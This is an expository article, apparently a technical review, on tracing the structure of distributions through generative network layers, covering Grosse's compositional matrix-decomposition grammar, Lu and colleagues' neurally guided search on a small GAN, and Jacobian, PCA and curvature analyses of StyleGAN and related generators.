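The average over u can't be computed exactly when u is binary or heavy-tailed. The approximation is designed to err on the low side, because an overestimate could lead to choosing a bad structure. The method first replaces the heavy-tailed parts with Gaussians and computes a lower bound for this easier model. It then estimates the ratio between the true and the easier model with annealed importance sampling, which moves from one to the other in small steps. This estimate is always positive and correct on average, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a one-in-ten chance of being more than ten times too high.

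The researchers acknowledged that predictive likelihood penalises extra complexity only when it makes predictions worse, so it does not favour a more compact description that predicts equally well. They suspected that marginal likelihood would. In *Model selection in compositional spaces* (2014), Grosse returned to the problem with a way to estimate marginal likelihood from separate estimates for each rule. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) compares many estimators of marginal likelihood on three of the grammar's basic forms: clustering, low rank and binary attributes.

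### The search and its stopping rule

The search applies every possible rule to G, scores the resulting formulas and keeps the best three. It then does the same to each of these three, keeping the best three of all the new formulas. The number of formulas to fit grows in proportion to the search depth, far more slowly than the number of possible formulas. The procedure works only if good complex structures can be built from simpler ones that already score well. This was nearly always true in the 2012 experiments, where keeping only the best formula at each step would almost always have given the same answer.

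A deeper formula replaces a shallower one only if

(S_i − S_(i−1)) / (N + D) > 1,

where S_i is the log score of the best formula at level i, summed over all N rows and D columns. The unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat makes an outcome e, or about 2.7, times as probable. For a 200 × 200 matrix, the total gain has to exceed 400 nats. For a layer of 256 units recorded on 1,000 noise vectors, it has to exceed 1,256.

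Grosse and colleagues called this threshold "arbitrary but consistent". They needed it to get a single answer from each test, but suggested that in practice a user might prefer to examine the best formula at every level and the size of each gain. In the Senate votes, for example, five formulas at the third level had scores that did not differ significantly, and none cleared the threshold. All five contained clusters of senators and votes but described the variation within those clusters differently.

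The grammar also permits formulas that make no sense, such as G(MG + G) + G, which looks for clusters among the hidden dimensions of a low-rank fit. Those dimensions are not unique. For any invertible matrix A, the product of coordinates U and directions V equals (UA)(A⁻¹V), so one can mix the dimensions without changing the data. Any clusters among them therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of A. The researchers never saw their search select such a formula. The same ambiguity affects every GG + G result for a hidden layer, so the data can determine the plane that the directions span but not the individual directions.

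### Replacing trial and error with a trained network

Trying every rule at every step is slow. Neurally-Guided Structure Inference (NG-SI), a method by Lu and colleagues, uses a convolutional network called the neural guider to estimate which rule best fits a matrix. The search then tests only the few rules with the highest estimated probabilities. NG-SI reuses the 2012 programs for splitting a matrix into components and scoring the results.

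The guider learns entirely from synthetic data. To make each example, the computer picks a rule at random, generates a matrix from it and uses the rule as the correct answer. Training ran for 100,000 steps with 100 matrices each, or ten million matrices in all. The paper describes the guider as an 8-layer network, although its supplement lists nine convolutional layers. The network takes a 200 × 200 grid as input. Smaller matrices get a border of zeros, and a second grid marks which entries are real.

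The guider is trained only on matrices generated by a single rule, but it can still help find deeper formulas because the search runs it again on each component after splitting a matrix. Identifying the structure of a co-clustered matrix, for example, takes one decision about row clusters and another about column clusters.

Lu and colleagues timed the original search and NG-SI on a 200 × 200 matrix. The original search took 16 minutes to reach depth one, 1 hour 32 minutes to reach depth two, and 5 hours 37 minutes to reach depth three. NG-SI took 2, 12 and 43 minutes. On other structures, NG-SI was between 3 and 39 times as fast as the original. At these speeds, searching five layers to depth three, one after another, would take about 28 hours with the original search and about three and a half hours with NG-SI, which is short enough to repeat the analysis several times.

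### Tests on matrices of known structure

To check whether the search finds the right answer, Grosse's team generated 200 × 200 matrices from ten structures, each with ten hidden dimensions. They kept the signal variance at 1 and set the noise variance to 0.1, 1, 3 or 10. The table lists their results, with the chosen formula wherever it was wrong.

| True structure | Noise 0.1 | Noise 1 | Noise 3 | Noise 10 |
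|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rank: GG + G | right | right | right | G |
| Clusters of rows: MG + G | right | right | right | right |
| Binary attributes: BG + G | (BG + G)G + G | right | right | right |
| Clusters of rows and columns: M(GMᵀ + G) + G | right | right | right | GMᵀ + G |
| Binary matrix factorisation: (BG + G)Bᵀ + G | (BG + G)(GBᵀ + G) + G | right | GG + G | GG + G |
| Clusters within a low-rank form: (MG + G)(GMᵀ + G) + G | right | right | GMᵀ + G | G |
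| Sparse coding: (exp(G) ∘ G)G + G | right | right | right | G |
| Dependent GSM: (exp(GG + G) ∘ G)G + G | sparse coding | sparse coding | sparse coding | BG + G |
| Random walk: CG + G | right | right | right | G |
| Linear dynamical system: (CG + G)G + G | right | right | right | BG + G |

The search correctly identified seven of the ten structures at both of the lowest noise levels. Surprisingly, it did worse at 0.1, with seven correct, than at 1, with nine. The two additional errors both involved binary attributes. The sampler had settled on the wrong attributes, and a more complicated formula scored better because its flexibility compensated for the mistake. Extra structure in the result can therefore come from a poor fit rather than from the data.

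With more noise, the search mostly chose simpler formulas, and at the highest level only two answers were right. The researchers called this graceful, which is fair for most rows of the table. But at noise 10 the search labelled both the dependent GSM and the linear dynamical system as binary attributes. That formula is simpler than the true ones but describes a different kind of data, so noise can make the answer misleading as well as simpler.

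Lu and colleagues repeated the test at a noise level of 1, running each method three times. The 2012 search again got nine of the ten right. NG-SI got eight, missing the dependent GSM and the linear dynamical system. Lu and colleagues attributed the second miss to the training data, in which few examples have rows that depend on earlier ones. This error matters little for a generator, whose rows are independent by design.

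They also trained a network to output a complete formula in one step. It got four of the ten structures right, and each of those four needs only one rule. Its training matrices, like the guider's, each came from a single rule, so it had no examples of deeper formulas. Its poor result supports splitting the problem into steps, but a similar network trained on deeper formulas might still work.

### Why both methods miss the dependent GSM

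Both methods labelled the dependent GSM as sparse coding. At the lowest noise level in the 2012 test, the correct formula had the highest score, but its lead over sparse coding was less than one nat per row and column, so the stopping rule rejected it. Lu and colleagues similarly attributed NG-SI's failure to the lower bound used for scoring, which does not separate the two formulas by a clear margin.

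The formulas suggest why the margin is small. Both give every coordinate a heavy-tailed distribution and differ only in whether the scales are related. Knowing that they are related helps to predict a held-out row, because its ten coordinates share those scales. It should help much less with a held-out column, which depends on the rows' coordinates, already determined by the other columns, and on the column's own directions, which are Gaussian under both formulas. Because the threshold applies to the average over rows and columns, each row of a 200 × 200 matrix has to gain about two nats if the columns contribute almost nothing.

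The search can find a dependent GSM in some data. On 1,000 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from natural images, the 2012 search chose low rank at the first level, sparse coding at the second and the dependent GSM at the third. Grosse and colleagues noted that researchers had proposed models of natural images in much the same order. Another formula, with binary attributes inside the scales, scored about as well. But when Lu and colleagues ran the 2012 search three times on image patches, it sometimes stopped at sparse coding instead of reaching the dependent GSM, and NG-SI stopped at sparse coding every time.

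If the method classifies a hidden layer's activations as sparse coding, they could therefore have either structure. A classification of dependent GSM is stronger evidence of related scales, because every error in these tests mistook dependent GSM for sparse coding.

### Which rules the guider confuses

Lu and colleagues also tested the guider alone, on new matrices from each of eight rules and from plain G. The average probability that it gave to the correct answer ranged from 0.86 to 0.98, and Lu and colleagues found that the largest confusions between two answers were around 0.06 to 0.07. They highlighted three pairs:

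- Clusters and binary attributes. M is a matrix of zeros and ones, like B, but with exactly one 1 in each row.
- Clusters and plain G. When the centres are close together compared with the scatter around them, the clusters merge into a single cloud.
- Binary attributes and random walks. The paper gives no reason for this one, but C also consists of zeros and ones.

Predictive likelihood can still correct this kind of confusion if the search tests several of the guider's suggestions. The simplest version of NG-SI follows only the top suggestion, and a wrong first step changes the components that every later step works with.

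Activations also differ from the guider's training matrices in ways these tests don't cover. Shuffling the rows of an activation matrix leaves the layer distribution unchanged, but it could change the output of a convolutional network, which processes neighbouring entries together. A researcher can check this by repeating the analysis with the rows in several random orders.

ReLU causes a more basic mismatch, because it leaves many activations at exactly zero and the rest positive. The grammar has no rule for cutting off negative values, and its heavy-tail rule produces numbers that are symmetric around zero and almost never equal to it. Pre-activations fit the grammar better, because each one is a weighted sum that can be positive or negative. With either activations or pre-activations, the search returns the grammar's best-scoring formula, even if that formula describes the layer poorly.

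## What did a layer-by-layer structure trace of a small GAN find?

Lu and colleagues trained a small generator to imitate artificial data with a known structure, the dependent GSM, and ran their structure search on each layer. The search labelled the first layer as plain Gaussian noise and the last two as heavy-tailed, with simpler structures in between. This overall pattern is more trustworthy than the labels for individual layers, and the first layer's label is certainly wrong.

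The experiment takes up one table and a few short paragraphs in a paper about faster structure search. The abstract and the conclusion don't mention GANs.

### A stack of distribution transformers

A University of Michigan lecture on image synthesis describes whole generative models as "distribution transformers" that start from a source distribution p(z). Lu and colleagues' experiment applies the same idea to single layers. Each layer turns one distribution into another, so naming the distributions before and after a layer summarizes what the layer does. If the structure is low rank before a layer and sparse coding after it, the layer has made the hidden coordinates heavy-tailed.

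This view leaves out what happens to individual samples. A layer that rotates a round Gaussian cloud moves almost every sample, but the cloud looks the same afterwards, so a trace would show no change.

### The generator and its training data

The generator passes 128 independent Gaussian numbers through five fully connected layers of 256 units, with ReLU after every layer except the last. If every layer has biases, the generator has about 296,000 trainable parameters. Lu and colleagues trained it with WGAN-GP for 10,000 generator updates, with four discriminator updates before each one.

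The training data were vectors drawn from "a set of dependent GSM distributions sampled from a common prior". The prior is a single recipe for generating the distributions, each with its own directions and scales. The paper doesn't give the number of distributions or the number of hidden coordinates in each.

The training data would fit the dependent GSM formula exactly if they came from a single distribution. They come from several, and each sample uses only the directions of its own distribution. We can still put all the directions in a single list and set the coordinates a sample doesn't use to zero. The coordinates then switch on and off in groups, so the pooled data resemble a dependent GSM but don't match it exactly.

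An artificial target has an advantage over photographs because the researchers know which label the output should get, though they don't know the correct labels for the hidden layers.

### The structures at each layer

In the table, s(G) is short for exp(G) ∘ G, and s(GG + G) is the version with related scales.

| Layer | Numbers per sample | Structure found | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise z | 128 | G | independent Gaussian numbers |
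| 1 | 256 | G | independent Gaussian numbers |
| 2 | 256 | MG + G | clusters of rows |
| 3 | 256 | GG + G or BG + G | low rank, or binary attributes |
| 4 | 256 | s(G)G + G | sparse coding |
| 5 (output) | 256 | s(G)G + G or s(GG + G)G + G | sparse coding, or dependent GSM |

Lu and colleagues list each structure next to a fully connected layer and list none in the separate rows for ReLU, so the labels appear to describe pre-activations.

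They write that the trace broadly fits what they call the "natural compositional structure" of their target. In this sequence, plain noise (G) first becomes low rank (GG + G), then sparse coding (s(G)G + G), and finally a dependent GSM, s(GG + G)G + G.

The paper claims only that detecting structures in this way can "partially reveal" how the generator transforms its input. Even so, the sequence it gives simplifies the results in the table by leaving out the clusters at layer two, the binary attributes at layer three, and one of the two structures found at the output.

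### Layer one is not unstructured

The pre-activations of the 256 units in layer one are weighted sums of the same 128 random numbers, so the units don't vary independently and the label G is wrong. The correct label is GG + G, with up to 128 hidden dimensions and no noise. If Lu and colleagues recorded activations after ReLU instead, G would still be wrong, because those are never negative.

A simple calculation would have exposed the error. The matrix formed from 200 noise vectors and 200 of the units has rank at most 129, because the noise contributes 128 dimensions and the biases contribute one. At least 71 of its 200 singular values are therefore zero, whereas a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has none that are exactly zero.

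The search may have missed the low rank because so many dimensions have similar strength. If the weights are independent random numbers, as they usually are when training starts, the correlation between two units is typically only about 0.09 in size, and the ten strongest directions together carry only about a fifth of the variance. In a fit with ten dimensions, the number in the synthetic test matrices, the other four fifths would count as noise, four times as strong as the signal. The search by Grosse and colleagues recognised low rank at a noise level of 3 but returned G at 10.

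The fitting program can use more than ten dimensions. It puts a Poisson prior on their number, which favours values near some average, and adds or removes dimensions as it runs. Lu and colleagues don't report how many dimensions it tried at layer one.

The mistake undermines the proposed sequence, in which low rank develops after an unstructured stage. The arithmetic guarantees low rank only at layer one, where the search found no structure. After the first ReLU, the activations can span all 256 directions, so any low rank at layer three would have to come from the later weights. Training may well have concentrated the variance in a few directions by layer three, but the trace can't show that low rank first appeared there.

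### Are there clusters at layer two?

The sequence that Lu and colleagues propose does not include clusters. The clusters may be an error, since the neural guider sometimes confuses clusters with a plain Gaussian (G). If layer two were really G, the table would match the sequence better.

Another possible cause is the average value of each unit. The formula G assumes that every column of the matrix has mean zero. The noise has mean zero, so the averages at layer one come only from the biases. But layer two receives the output of a ReLU, which is never negative, so its units generally have nonzero averages even without biases. In a network with random weights and no biases, these averages account for 1/π, or about 32%, of the mean square of the pre-activations at layer two.

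The clustering structure, MG + G, can fit the column means with a single cluster centred on them. For a row of 200 units, this improves the log score by about 38 nats over G, far more than the one nat per row and column that the original search requires. A single off-centre cloud of points could therefore be labelled as clustered.

Whether this happened depends on how the researchers prepared the data. In *compositional_structure_search*, the guide to his search software, Grosse warns that the code does no preprocessing and recommends standardising the data to zero mean and unit variance. Subtracting each column's mean would remove the problem, but subtracting one overall mean from the matrix would not. Lu and colleagues, who used the fitting and scoring methods from the 2012 work, don't describe this step. Nonzero averages can't explain the whole table, because layers three to five also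 have them but received other labels.

Real clusters are also plausible. If the target consists of several distributions, the generator has to match each sample to one of them, and it could do so by grouping noise vectors at layer two. Each cluster should then lead mostly to outputs from one distribution. Checking this would require the cluster assignments, but the paper doesn't report them or the number of clusters.

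### From low rank to sparse coding

At layer three the search found either continuous hidden coordinates or binary attributes. The two are hard to tell apart when there are many attributes, because the sum of many on-off contributions is close to Gaussian.

The next step, from low rank to sparse coding, is the most believable part of the trace, because a single ReLU layer can carry it out. Let a be a hidden coordinate with a standard normal distribution. Two units compute ReLU(a − 1) and ReLU(−a − 1), and the next weight matrix subtracts one from the other:

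x = ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(−a − 1).

The result is zero whenever a lies between −1 and 1, which is true of about 68% of samples. Its kurtosis is about 11.9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Doing this for every coordinate produces values that are mostly zero and occasionally large. The same weight matrix can mix these values into 256 pre-activations, which is close to sparse coding.

The example proves only that such a step is possible. Checking whether the trained generator works this way would require looking for such pairs of units in its weights.

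A ReLU generator can also imitate heavy tails only up to a point. Its slope is limited, so it stretches the noise by at most a fixed factor, and very far from zero its samples must thin out at least as fast as some Gaussian's. The scales in true sparse coding have no such limit because they are exponentials of Gaussian numbers. A sample of a few hundred or a thousand rows may contain too few extreme values to show the difference.

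### Did the output reach the target?

The output should be a dependent GSM, but the search sometimes labelled it sparse coding. The search made the same mistake in all three runs on true dependent GSM samples, so even a perfect generator could get this label. A generator that had learned heavy tails but no relation between the scales could get it too.

The dependent GSM label is better evidence of related scales. Oddly, some runs gave this label to the generator's output, but none of the three runs gave it to true samples. The target distributions may have had more strongly related scales than the test matrices. Alternatively, the generator may have simplified the relation into something easier to detect, such as one number per sample that scales all the coordinates together. Grosse and colleagues found this simple form in natural image patches, where the search did recognise a dependent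 GSM.

Running the search on the training vectors would help settle the matter. If they produced the same two labels about as often as the generated vectors, the search would have found no difference between the two sets. Lu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

The last two layers may also have the same structure. Sparse coding is the only label for layer four and one of two labels for layer five, so the trace doesn't establish that the final layer added anything.

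### Building a formula and building a sample

Even a perfectly clean trace would leave a problem with the proposed explanation. The sequence from G to the dependent GSM is the order in which the grammar builds the formula. It is also the order in which the 2012 search produced increasingly detailed descriptions of a single set of image patches, which did not change between steps.

Generating a sample from a dependent GSM takes a different route:

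1. Draw a few shared random numbers, mix them and add noise. This gives the logarithms of the scales, which are related from the start.
2. Take exponentials to get the scales.
3. Multiply each scale by an independent Gaussian number to get the hidden coordinates.
4. Mix the coordinates using the directions, and add noise.

Sparse coding with independent scales never occurs in this procedure. A program that followed the procedure would produce exactly the right output, even though none of its layers would match the third formula in the sequence.

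A trained generator need not follow this procedure either. Its ReLU layers are piecewise affine, so they can only approximate the products in step 3. It could plausibly produce heavy tails first and relate the scales later, as Lu and colleagues' sequence implies. But the paper gives no reason to expect the layers to follow the grammar's order, so the apparent match needs stronger evidence than a table with ambiguous entries.

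Lu and colleagues also set no rule in advance for what would count as a mismatch. They called the trace consistent despite an unexpected structure at layer two and alternatives at two other layers. Heavy tails at layer one that disappeared by layer three would presumably have counted against their reading, but many less orderly sequences could have passed as consistent.

### What the paper leaves out

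Lu and colleagues ran the experiment "multiple times" and report the "top-ranked structures" for each layer. They don't say how many runs they did, or whether they retrained the GAN each time or only repeated the search. Only retraining would show whether different generators develop the same structures, because repeating the search tests just the stability of the detector.

The alternatives at layers three and five are also ambiguous. They may be results from different runs, as in the paper's main results table, or close competitors within each run. If they come from different runs, the labels at these two layers could pair in four ways, and readers can't tell which pairings occurred. Perhaps no single run produced both low rank at layer three and a dependent GSM at the output.

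Lu and colleagues give no scores for the GAN, though scores would help with several of these doubts. Grosse's software reports the improvement in log score at each level of the search, along with z-scores that measure each improvement relative to its random variation. These numbers would show whether MG + G beat G at layer two by a wide margin or narrowly.

The paper also gives no measure of how well the generated vectors match the target. An exact match is impossible if the target includes independent noise in all 256 numbers, as its formula implies, because the generator's outputs lie on a surface of at most 128 dimensions. The quality of the match affects how to interpret the trace, because if the generator fits poorly, its hidden layers show how a network fails to make a dependent GSM. The paper also has no untrained generator as a control, so it can't separate the effects of training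 from those of the architecture.

It's also unclear how the activation matrix fit into the neural guider, which takes a 200 × 200 grid as input. The matrix has 256 columns, and padding with zeros can't make it smaller. Lu and colleagues must have had the same problem with their image patches, which filled 1,000 rows. They presumably cropped or resized large matrices, but the paper doesn't describe how.

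Cropping would do little harm, since a low-rank or clustered matrix stays low-rank or clustered when some units are removed. Resizing by averaging neighbouring entries would be worse, because neighbouring units in a fully connected layer are no more related than any others. Only the guider imposes the size limit. Grosse's search has default settings for matrices of up to 1,000 × 1,000, so it could run on all 256 units without the guider, though much more slowly.

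### Replications and later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the trace or applied the same grammar to an image generator. The project page at MIT CSAIL offers code for matrix decomposition and lists only the 2012 paper as a related publication. The code's instructions cover repeating the tests on synthetic matrices and image patches, but not the GAN.

Repeating the experiment should take few resources by current standards, because the generator is tiny, the training data are artificial, and a guided search of all five layers takes only a few hours. The missing details would prevent an exact copy, but a new version could vary the number of target distributions and test whether the clusters at layer two change too.

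An image generator would be harder to trace. Its layers contain many more numbers than the search was built to handle, and the grammar has no rule for how neighbouring positions in a feature map are related. Research on image generators has mostly taken other approaches. For example, *Visualizing and Understanding GANs* (Bau, 2019) identifies units associated with particular objects and alters them to see how the image changes.

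## How do the dimension and shape of the distribution change with depth?

A structure search can only return labels in its grammar, but other measurements don't need a list of named structures. A researcher can count the directions in which a layer's activations vary, measure the variation along each one, or count the separate pieces and holes in the cloud of samples. These methods also work on image generators, and most of the evidence comes from StyleGAN and StyleGAN2.

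Each measurement reduces a distribution to a few numbers, so very different distributions can give the same result. The four distributions in this table all lie in the plane, with mean zero, variance 1 in each coordinate and no correlation between the coordinates.

| Distribution | Local dimension | Separate pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussian cloud | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cloud with two independent heavy-tailed coordinates | 2 | 1 | 0 |
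| Ring of radius √2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four points on the axes, √2 from the centre | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Their covariance matrices are identical, so covariance analysis can't distinguish them. Local dimension identifies the ring and the four points, but no measurement in the table distinguishes the Gaussian cloud from the heavy-tailed one. Low rank and sparse coding differ in the same way as these two clouds, so these measurements could not confirm the step from one to the other in Lu and colleagues' trace.

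### Counting directions with the Jacobian

The local dimension of a layer's distribution is the rank of J, the Jacobian of the map from the noise to that layer's activations, evaluated at one noise vector. The singular value decomposition of J matches a set of perpendicular directions in noise space with a set of perpendicular directions in activation space. Each singular value is the ratio of the distance the activations move to the length of a small step in the matching noise direction. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, but in a trained network many are tiny and few are exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off below which they count as zero.

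*Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (Choi, Hwang et al., 2022) bases its cut-off on random matrix theory. It models J as a low-rank matrix plus independent Gaussian noise. The Tracy–Widom distribution describes how large the biggest eigenvalue of pure noise is likely to be. The algorithm goes through the squared singular values from largest to smallest, estimating the noise level at each one from the values after it. It stops when noise alone could produce a value as large as the current one. The noise is a modelling assumption, since J is deterministic once z is fixed.

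Applied directly, this method gave dimensions above 200 because the smallest singular values, about a billionth of the largest, made the estimated noise level far too low. The researchers therefore first discarded every squared singular value below a fixed fraction of the largest, trying fractions of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. A fraction of 0.01 removes directions along which the activations move less than 10% as fast as along the top direction, and 0.0005 removes those below about 2%.

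### The narrowing of StyleGAN2's mapping network

Choi and colleagues applied the method to the mapping network of a StyleGAN2 trained on photographs of faces. This network has eight fully connected layers of 512 units. They estimated the local dimension of each layer at 1,000 noise vectors. They focused on layers three to eight because the estimates for layer one were unstable at the two most lenient settings.

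The estimated dimension fell steadily from layer three to layer eight. Stricter settings lowered all the estimates but left the order of the layers unchanged. By layer eight, the 150th singular value was about 0.5% of the largest. For one latent vector, the strictest setting left 44 of 512 possible directions. Moving along these directions changed features such as gender, skin colour and age, while moving along directions ranked much lower made only minor changes.

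The exact dimension probably stays the same. Each of these layers has as many outputs as inputs, and its nonlinearity is a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero. Such a layer can be inverted unless its weight matrix happens to be singular. The estimates fall because the layers stretch some directions much more than others.

Suppose every layer stretches one direction twice as much as another, so that the ratio between them is 16 after four layers and 64 after six. The strictest setting drops the weaker direction at layer four, where the ratio first passes 10, and the most lenient drops it at layer six, where the ratio first passes about 45. The number of directions that remain at a given layer depends on the threshold, but it falls with depth under any threshold. An untrained mapping network would probably show some decline too, because products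 of random matrices also stretch directions more unevenly as more matrices are multiplied.

To check their dimension estimates, Choi and colleagues moved w a distance of 2 along one local direction and searched for a noise vector that would produce the new point. The remaining error was larger for directions further down the list, which means the distribution extends less far along them. With the fraction set to 0.005, the estimated dimension was close to the position in the list where the error began to rise sharply.

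They also tried an earlier method that assumes noise affects only a few entries of the matrix. Its estimate of the dimension kept falling as they strengthened the denoising, which they took as evidence against that assumption. The decline could also mean that the singular values have no natural gap, in which case no method would find a single correct dimension.

### Does the mapping network straighten the noise?

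The usual argument for a mapping network is that training can shape the distribution of w to fit the data, whereas the designers fix the distribution of z. Suppose the training photographs include adults with and without beards but no bearded children. The noise fills its space evenly, so if one straight direction of z controlled age and another controlled beards, some noise vectors would produce bearded children. To avoid this, the generator has to bend these directions somewhere. The mapping network can do this, so that age and beards vary along straighter directions in w, and w has no region for the missing combination.

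Choi and colleagues point out that StyleGAN's designers supported this idea with scores that rely on a pretrained feature extractor or a classifier of image attributes, and they propose a score, Distortion, that uses neither. Distortion takes the main local directions at two random noise vectors and measures the angles between the flat sheets they span at a given layer. It then divides the result by the same measure for two noise vectors only 0.1 apart. A layer whose distribution lies on a nearly flat sheet gets a low score.

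Layers seven and eight scored lowest in every StyleGAN model tested. In the StyleGAN2 model trained on faces, layer three scored highest and layer seven lowest, so the straightest representation was one layer before w. These results support the idea that later layers of the mapping network are straighter than the middle ones. But the score depends only on the orientation of the sheets, so a Gaussian and a set of clusters on the same flat sheet would get the same score.

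### The distribution of w

Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, plotted the coordinates of w, the mapping network's output, singly and in pairs, and found their distributions highly irregular. The network's last step is a leaky ReLU with slope 0.2, so applying a leaky ReLU with slope 5 recovers the pre-activations, v, exactly. In the same kinds of plots, v looked Gaussian.

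If v is exactly Gaussian, its mean vector and covariance matrix describe it completely. One linear layer followed by a leaky ReLU could then turn Gaussian noise into the same distribution of w, and the synthesis network would produce the same distribution of images. The other seven layers of the mapping network would affect only which noise vector leads to which image, though they might still have helped during training.

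However, plotting coordinates one or two at a time can't establish that 512 numbers are jointly Gaussian. For example, if a, b and c are independent standard Gaussians and we flip the sign of c whenever abc is negative, every pair is still independent and Gaussian, so all the plots look Gaussian, but the point (a, b, c) is never in the half of the space where abc is negative. Also, each entry of v is a weighted sum of 512 activations, and such sums often look roughly Gaussian whatever the weights.

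Wulff and Torralba used the Gaussian model to improve inversion, the search for a latent vector that reproduces a given image. They added a penalty for values of v that are unlikely under the model. On generated faces, for which they knew the true w, the average distance between the recovered and true vectors fell from 18.0 to 3.1. The Gaussian is therefore a useful approximation, but another penalty that kept vectors close to the bulk of the distribution might also have helped.

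They also found that images with visible defects, such as flower-like patches on a head, tended to have unusually large values along the directions of v with the most variance. The defects therefore came from rare samples far from the centre, which the layer's dimension and typical width do not describe.

### Principal components of early layers

Wulff and Torralba found those directions with principal component analysis. The method finds the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the samples vary along them. Principal components describe the whole cloud of activations, whereas the Jacobian describes the neighbourhood of one noise vector. On a ring, for example, the Jacobian gives one direction at each point, but principal component analysis gives two components with equal variance.

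*GANSpace* (2020) applied this method to the activations of early layers and used the components as controls for image editing. Moving a face along a component could change its wrinkles or hair colour.

Principal component analysis doesn't need samples at the first layer of a fully connected generator. The pre-activations have covariance WWᵀ, so the components are singular vectors of the weight matrix W. SeFa, a 2021 method, takes its editing directions from the first weight matrix applied to the noise. After a nonlinearity, the covariance depends on more than one layer's weights, and researchers usually estimate it from samples.

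A single set of directions works best if the distribution is flat. Choi and colleagues moved latent vectors along either the first GANSpace component or the first local direction, and compared the quality of the resulting images by Fréchet inception distance. In three StyleGAN2 models, the disadvantage of GANSpace was larger in layers with higher Distortion, with correlations of 0.98, 0.81 and 0.70, though each correlation comes from only a handful of layers. The pattern makes sense because a straight path leaves a curved distribution sooner than a flat one.

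Variance also isn't the same as influence, and principal component analysis can rank a direction first even if the later layers ignore it.

### How unevenly the image responds

Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured influence on the image itself. They started with a distance between two images based on the features of a pretrained vision network, which roughly matches human judgments of similarity. Near a latent vector z, the squared distance caused by a small step δ is approximately

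d²(z, z + δ) ≈ δᵀHδ,

where H is a matrix that depends on z. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the directions along which the image changes fastest. If one uses ordinary Euclidean distance between the activations of a layer instead, H is JᵀJ and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values that Choi and colleagues counted. The same calculation can therefore be repeated at any layer.

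Wang and Ponce computed H at 100 to 1,000 positions in each of several generators, including DCGAN, Progressive GAN, BigGAN and both versions of StyleGAN. In every generator, a few directions dominated, and its eigenvalues spanned five to ten orders of magnitude. In BigGAN, the top directions changed the angle of an animal's head, its size and its distance from the camera. Lower directions changed the background, the shading or barely visible details. More than half of the people shown the effect of moving along the lowest directions saw no change.

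This imbalance is hard to detect by sampling random directions. The speed of image change along a random direction is a weighted average of all n eigenvalues, and its variance is only 2/(n + 2) times theirs. For BigGAN's 256 latent dimensions, its standard deviation is about 9% of the eigenvalues' standard deviation. Almost every random direction therefore changes the image at a moderate rate, even though some directions change it very quickly and others very slowly.

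In StyleGAN2, at least, the unevenness arises both in the mapping network and during image synthesis. Choi and colleagues' singular values show that it grows with each layer of the mapping network. But the mapping network can't be the only source, because DCGAN is uneven too and has no mapping network, and in StyleGAN the image also responds unevenly to changes in w, which enters after the mapping network.

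Wang and Ponce also tested whether the same directions dominate at different positions. They took the eigenvectors at one position, computed how strongly the image responded to them at a second, and correlated the logarithms of these responses with those of the second position's eigenvalues. The average correlation was 0.92 to 0.99 for DCGAN-type generators. For the two StyleGANs, it was 0.64 to 0.73 in z and 0.87 to 0.89 in w. The image therefore responds more consistently to directions in w than in z, which agrees with the idea that the mapping network absorbs some of the bending.

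The weak directions make the strong ones harder to interpret. If moving along a vector u makes a face look older, and moving along v changes almost nothing, then moving along u + v also makes the face look older. Two vectors can therefore point in quite different directions and have the same effect. Wang and Ponce removed large parts of several published editing directions and found that the effects on the image stayed the same.

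The matrix H is also local and doesn't depend on how often each latent vector occurs. Two noise distributions fed through the same generator would give the same H at every point, even if one produced clusters of images and the other an even spread.

### Building linear directions into every layer

Instead of searching for important directions in a finished generator, a designer can build them in. He, Kan and Shan (2021), in *EigenGAN*, gave each layer i its own small noise vector z_i and added

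U_i L_i z_i + μ_i

to the layer's features, after a simple transformation. The columns of U_i are directions that a penalty keeps perpendicular and of unit length. L_i is a diagonal matrix that sets the strength of each direction, and μ_i is an offset. The generator has six such layers with six directions each, so it receives 36 controllable numbers as well as ordinary noise at the first layer.

Each EigenGAN layer can add up to six dimensions to the distribution. StyleGAN's fresh noise also adds dimensions, but EigenGAN adds them only along a few learned directions. The next nonlinearity bends these directions, and the next layer adds new straight ones.

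For a model with one linear layer,

x = ULz + μ + σε,

The maximum-likelihood choice of U consists of the leading principal components of the data, as He and colleagues proved. The covariance of x is UL²Uᵀ + σ²I, so the model describes a few strong directions with equal noise in all the others. Unlike a GG + G fit, this model can identify individual directions if no two have the same strength, because the columns of U are perpendicular and L is diagonal.

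GAN training doesn't maximise likelihood. This makes no difference if the data have exactly the model's form, because any loss that reaches its minimum only at a perfect match gives the model and the data the same covariance at that minimum. The effect is less clear when the data have more dimensions than the model. He et al. tested this case with five GAN losses on small artificial data sets. For data of rank 5 or 10, the learned directions and the principal components had average cosine similarities between 0.87 and 1.00. For data of rank 20, the similarity fell to between 0.72 and 0.84 when the model had to find five or ten directions. They attributed this to unstable learning in higher dimensions. Another possible cause is that several components had similar variances, which would make the individual directions hard to determine.

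No such proof exists for the full six-layer generator, but its layer noise controls most of the variation in its images, while the ordinary noise makes only subtle changes. When He and colleagues removed the linear subspaces and added the layer noise directly to the features, these roles reversed. The directions also differ between training runs. For example, gender and pose have separate directions in some runs, but a single direction changes both in others. EigenGAN's directions are easy to find because its designers built them in, so they are weak evidence about the hidden layers of an ordinary generator.

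### When the early layers hardly vary

The early layers of the transformer generator that Hyun and colleagues built have almost no variation to narrow, unlike StyleGAN2's mapping network. Hyun and colleagues found that deleting early blocks barely changes the images. They also compared the features before and after each block, and the features at the same block for different noise vectors and the same class. Both comparisons used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Both similarities were close to 1 in the early blocks without the extra training signal in the middle of the network, and adding the signal lowered them.

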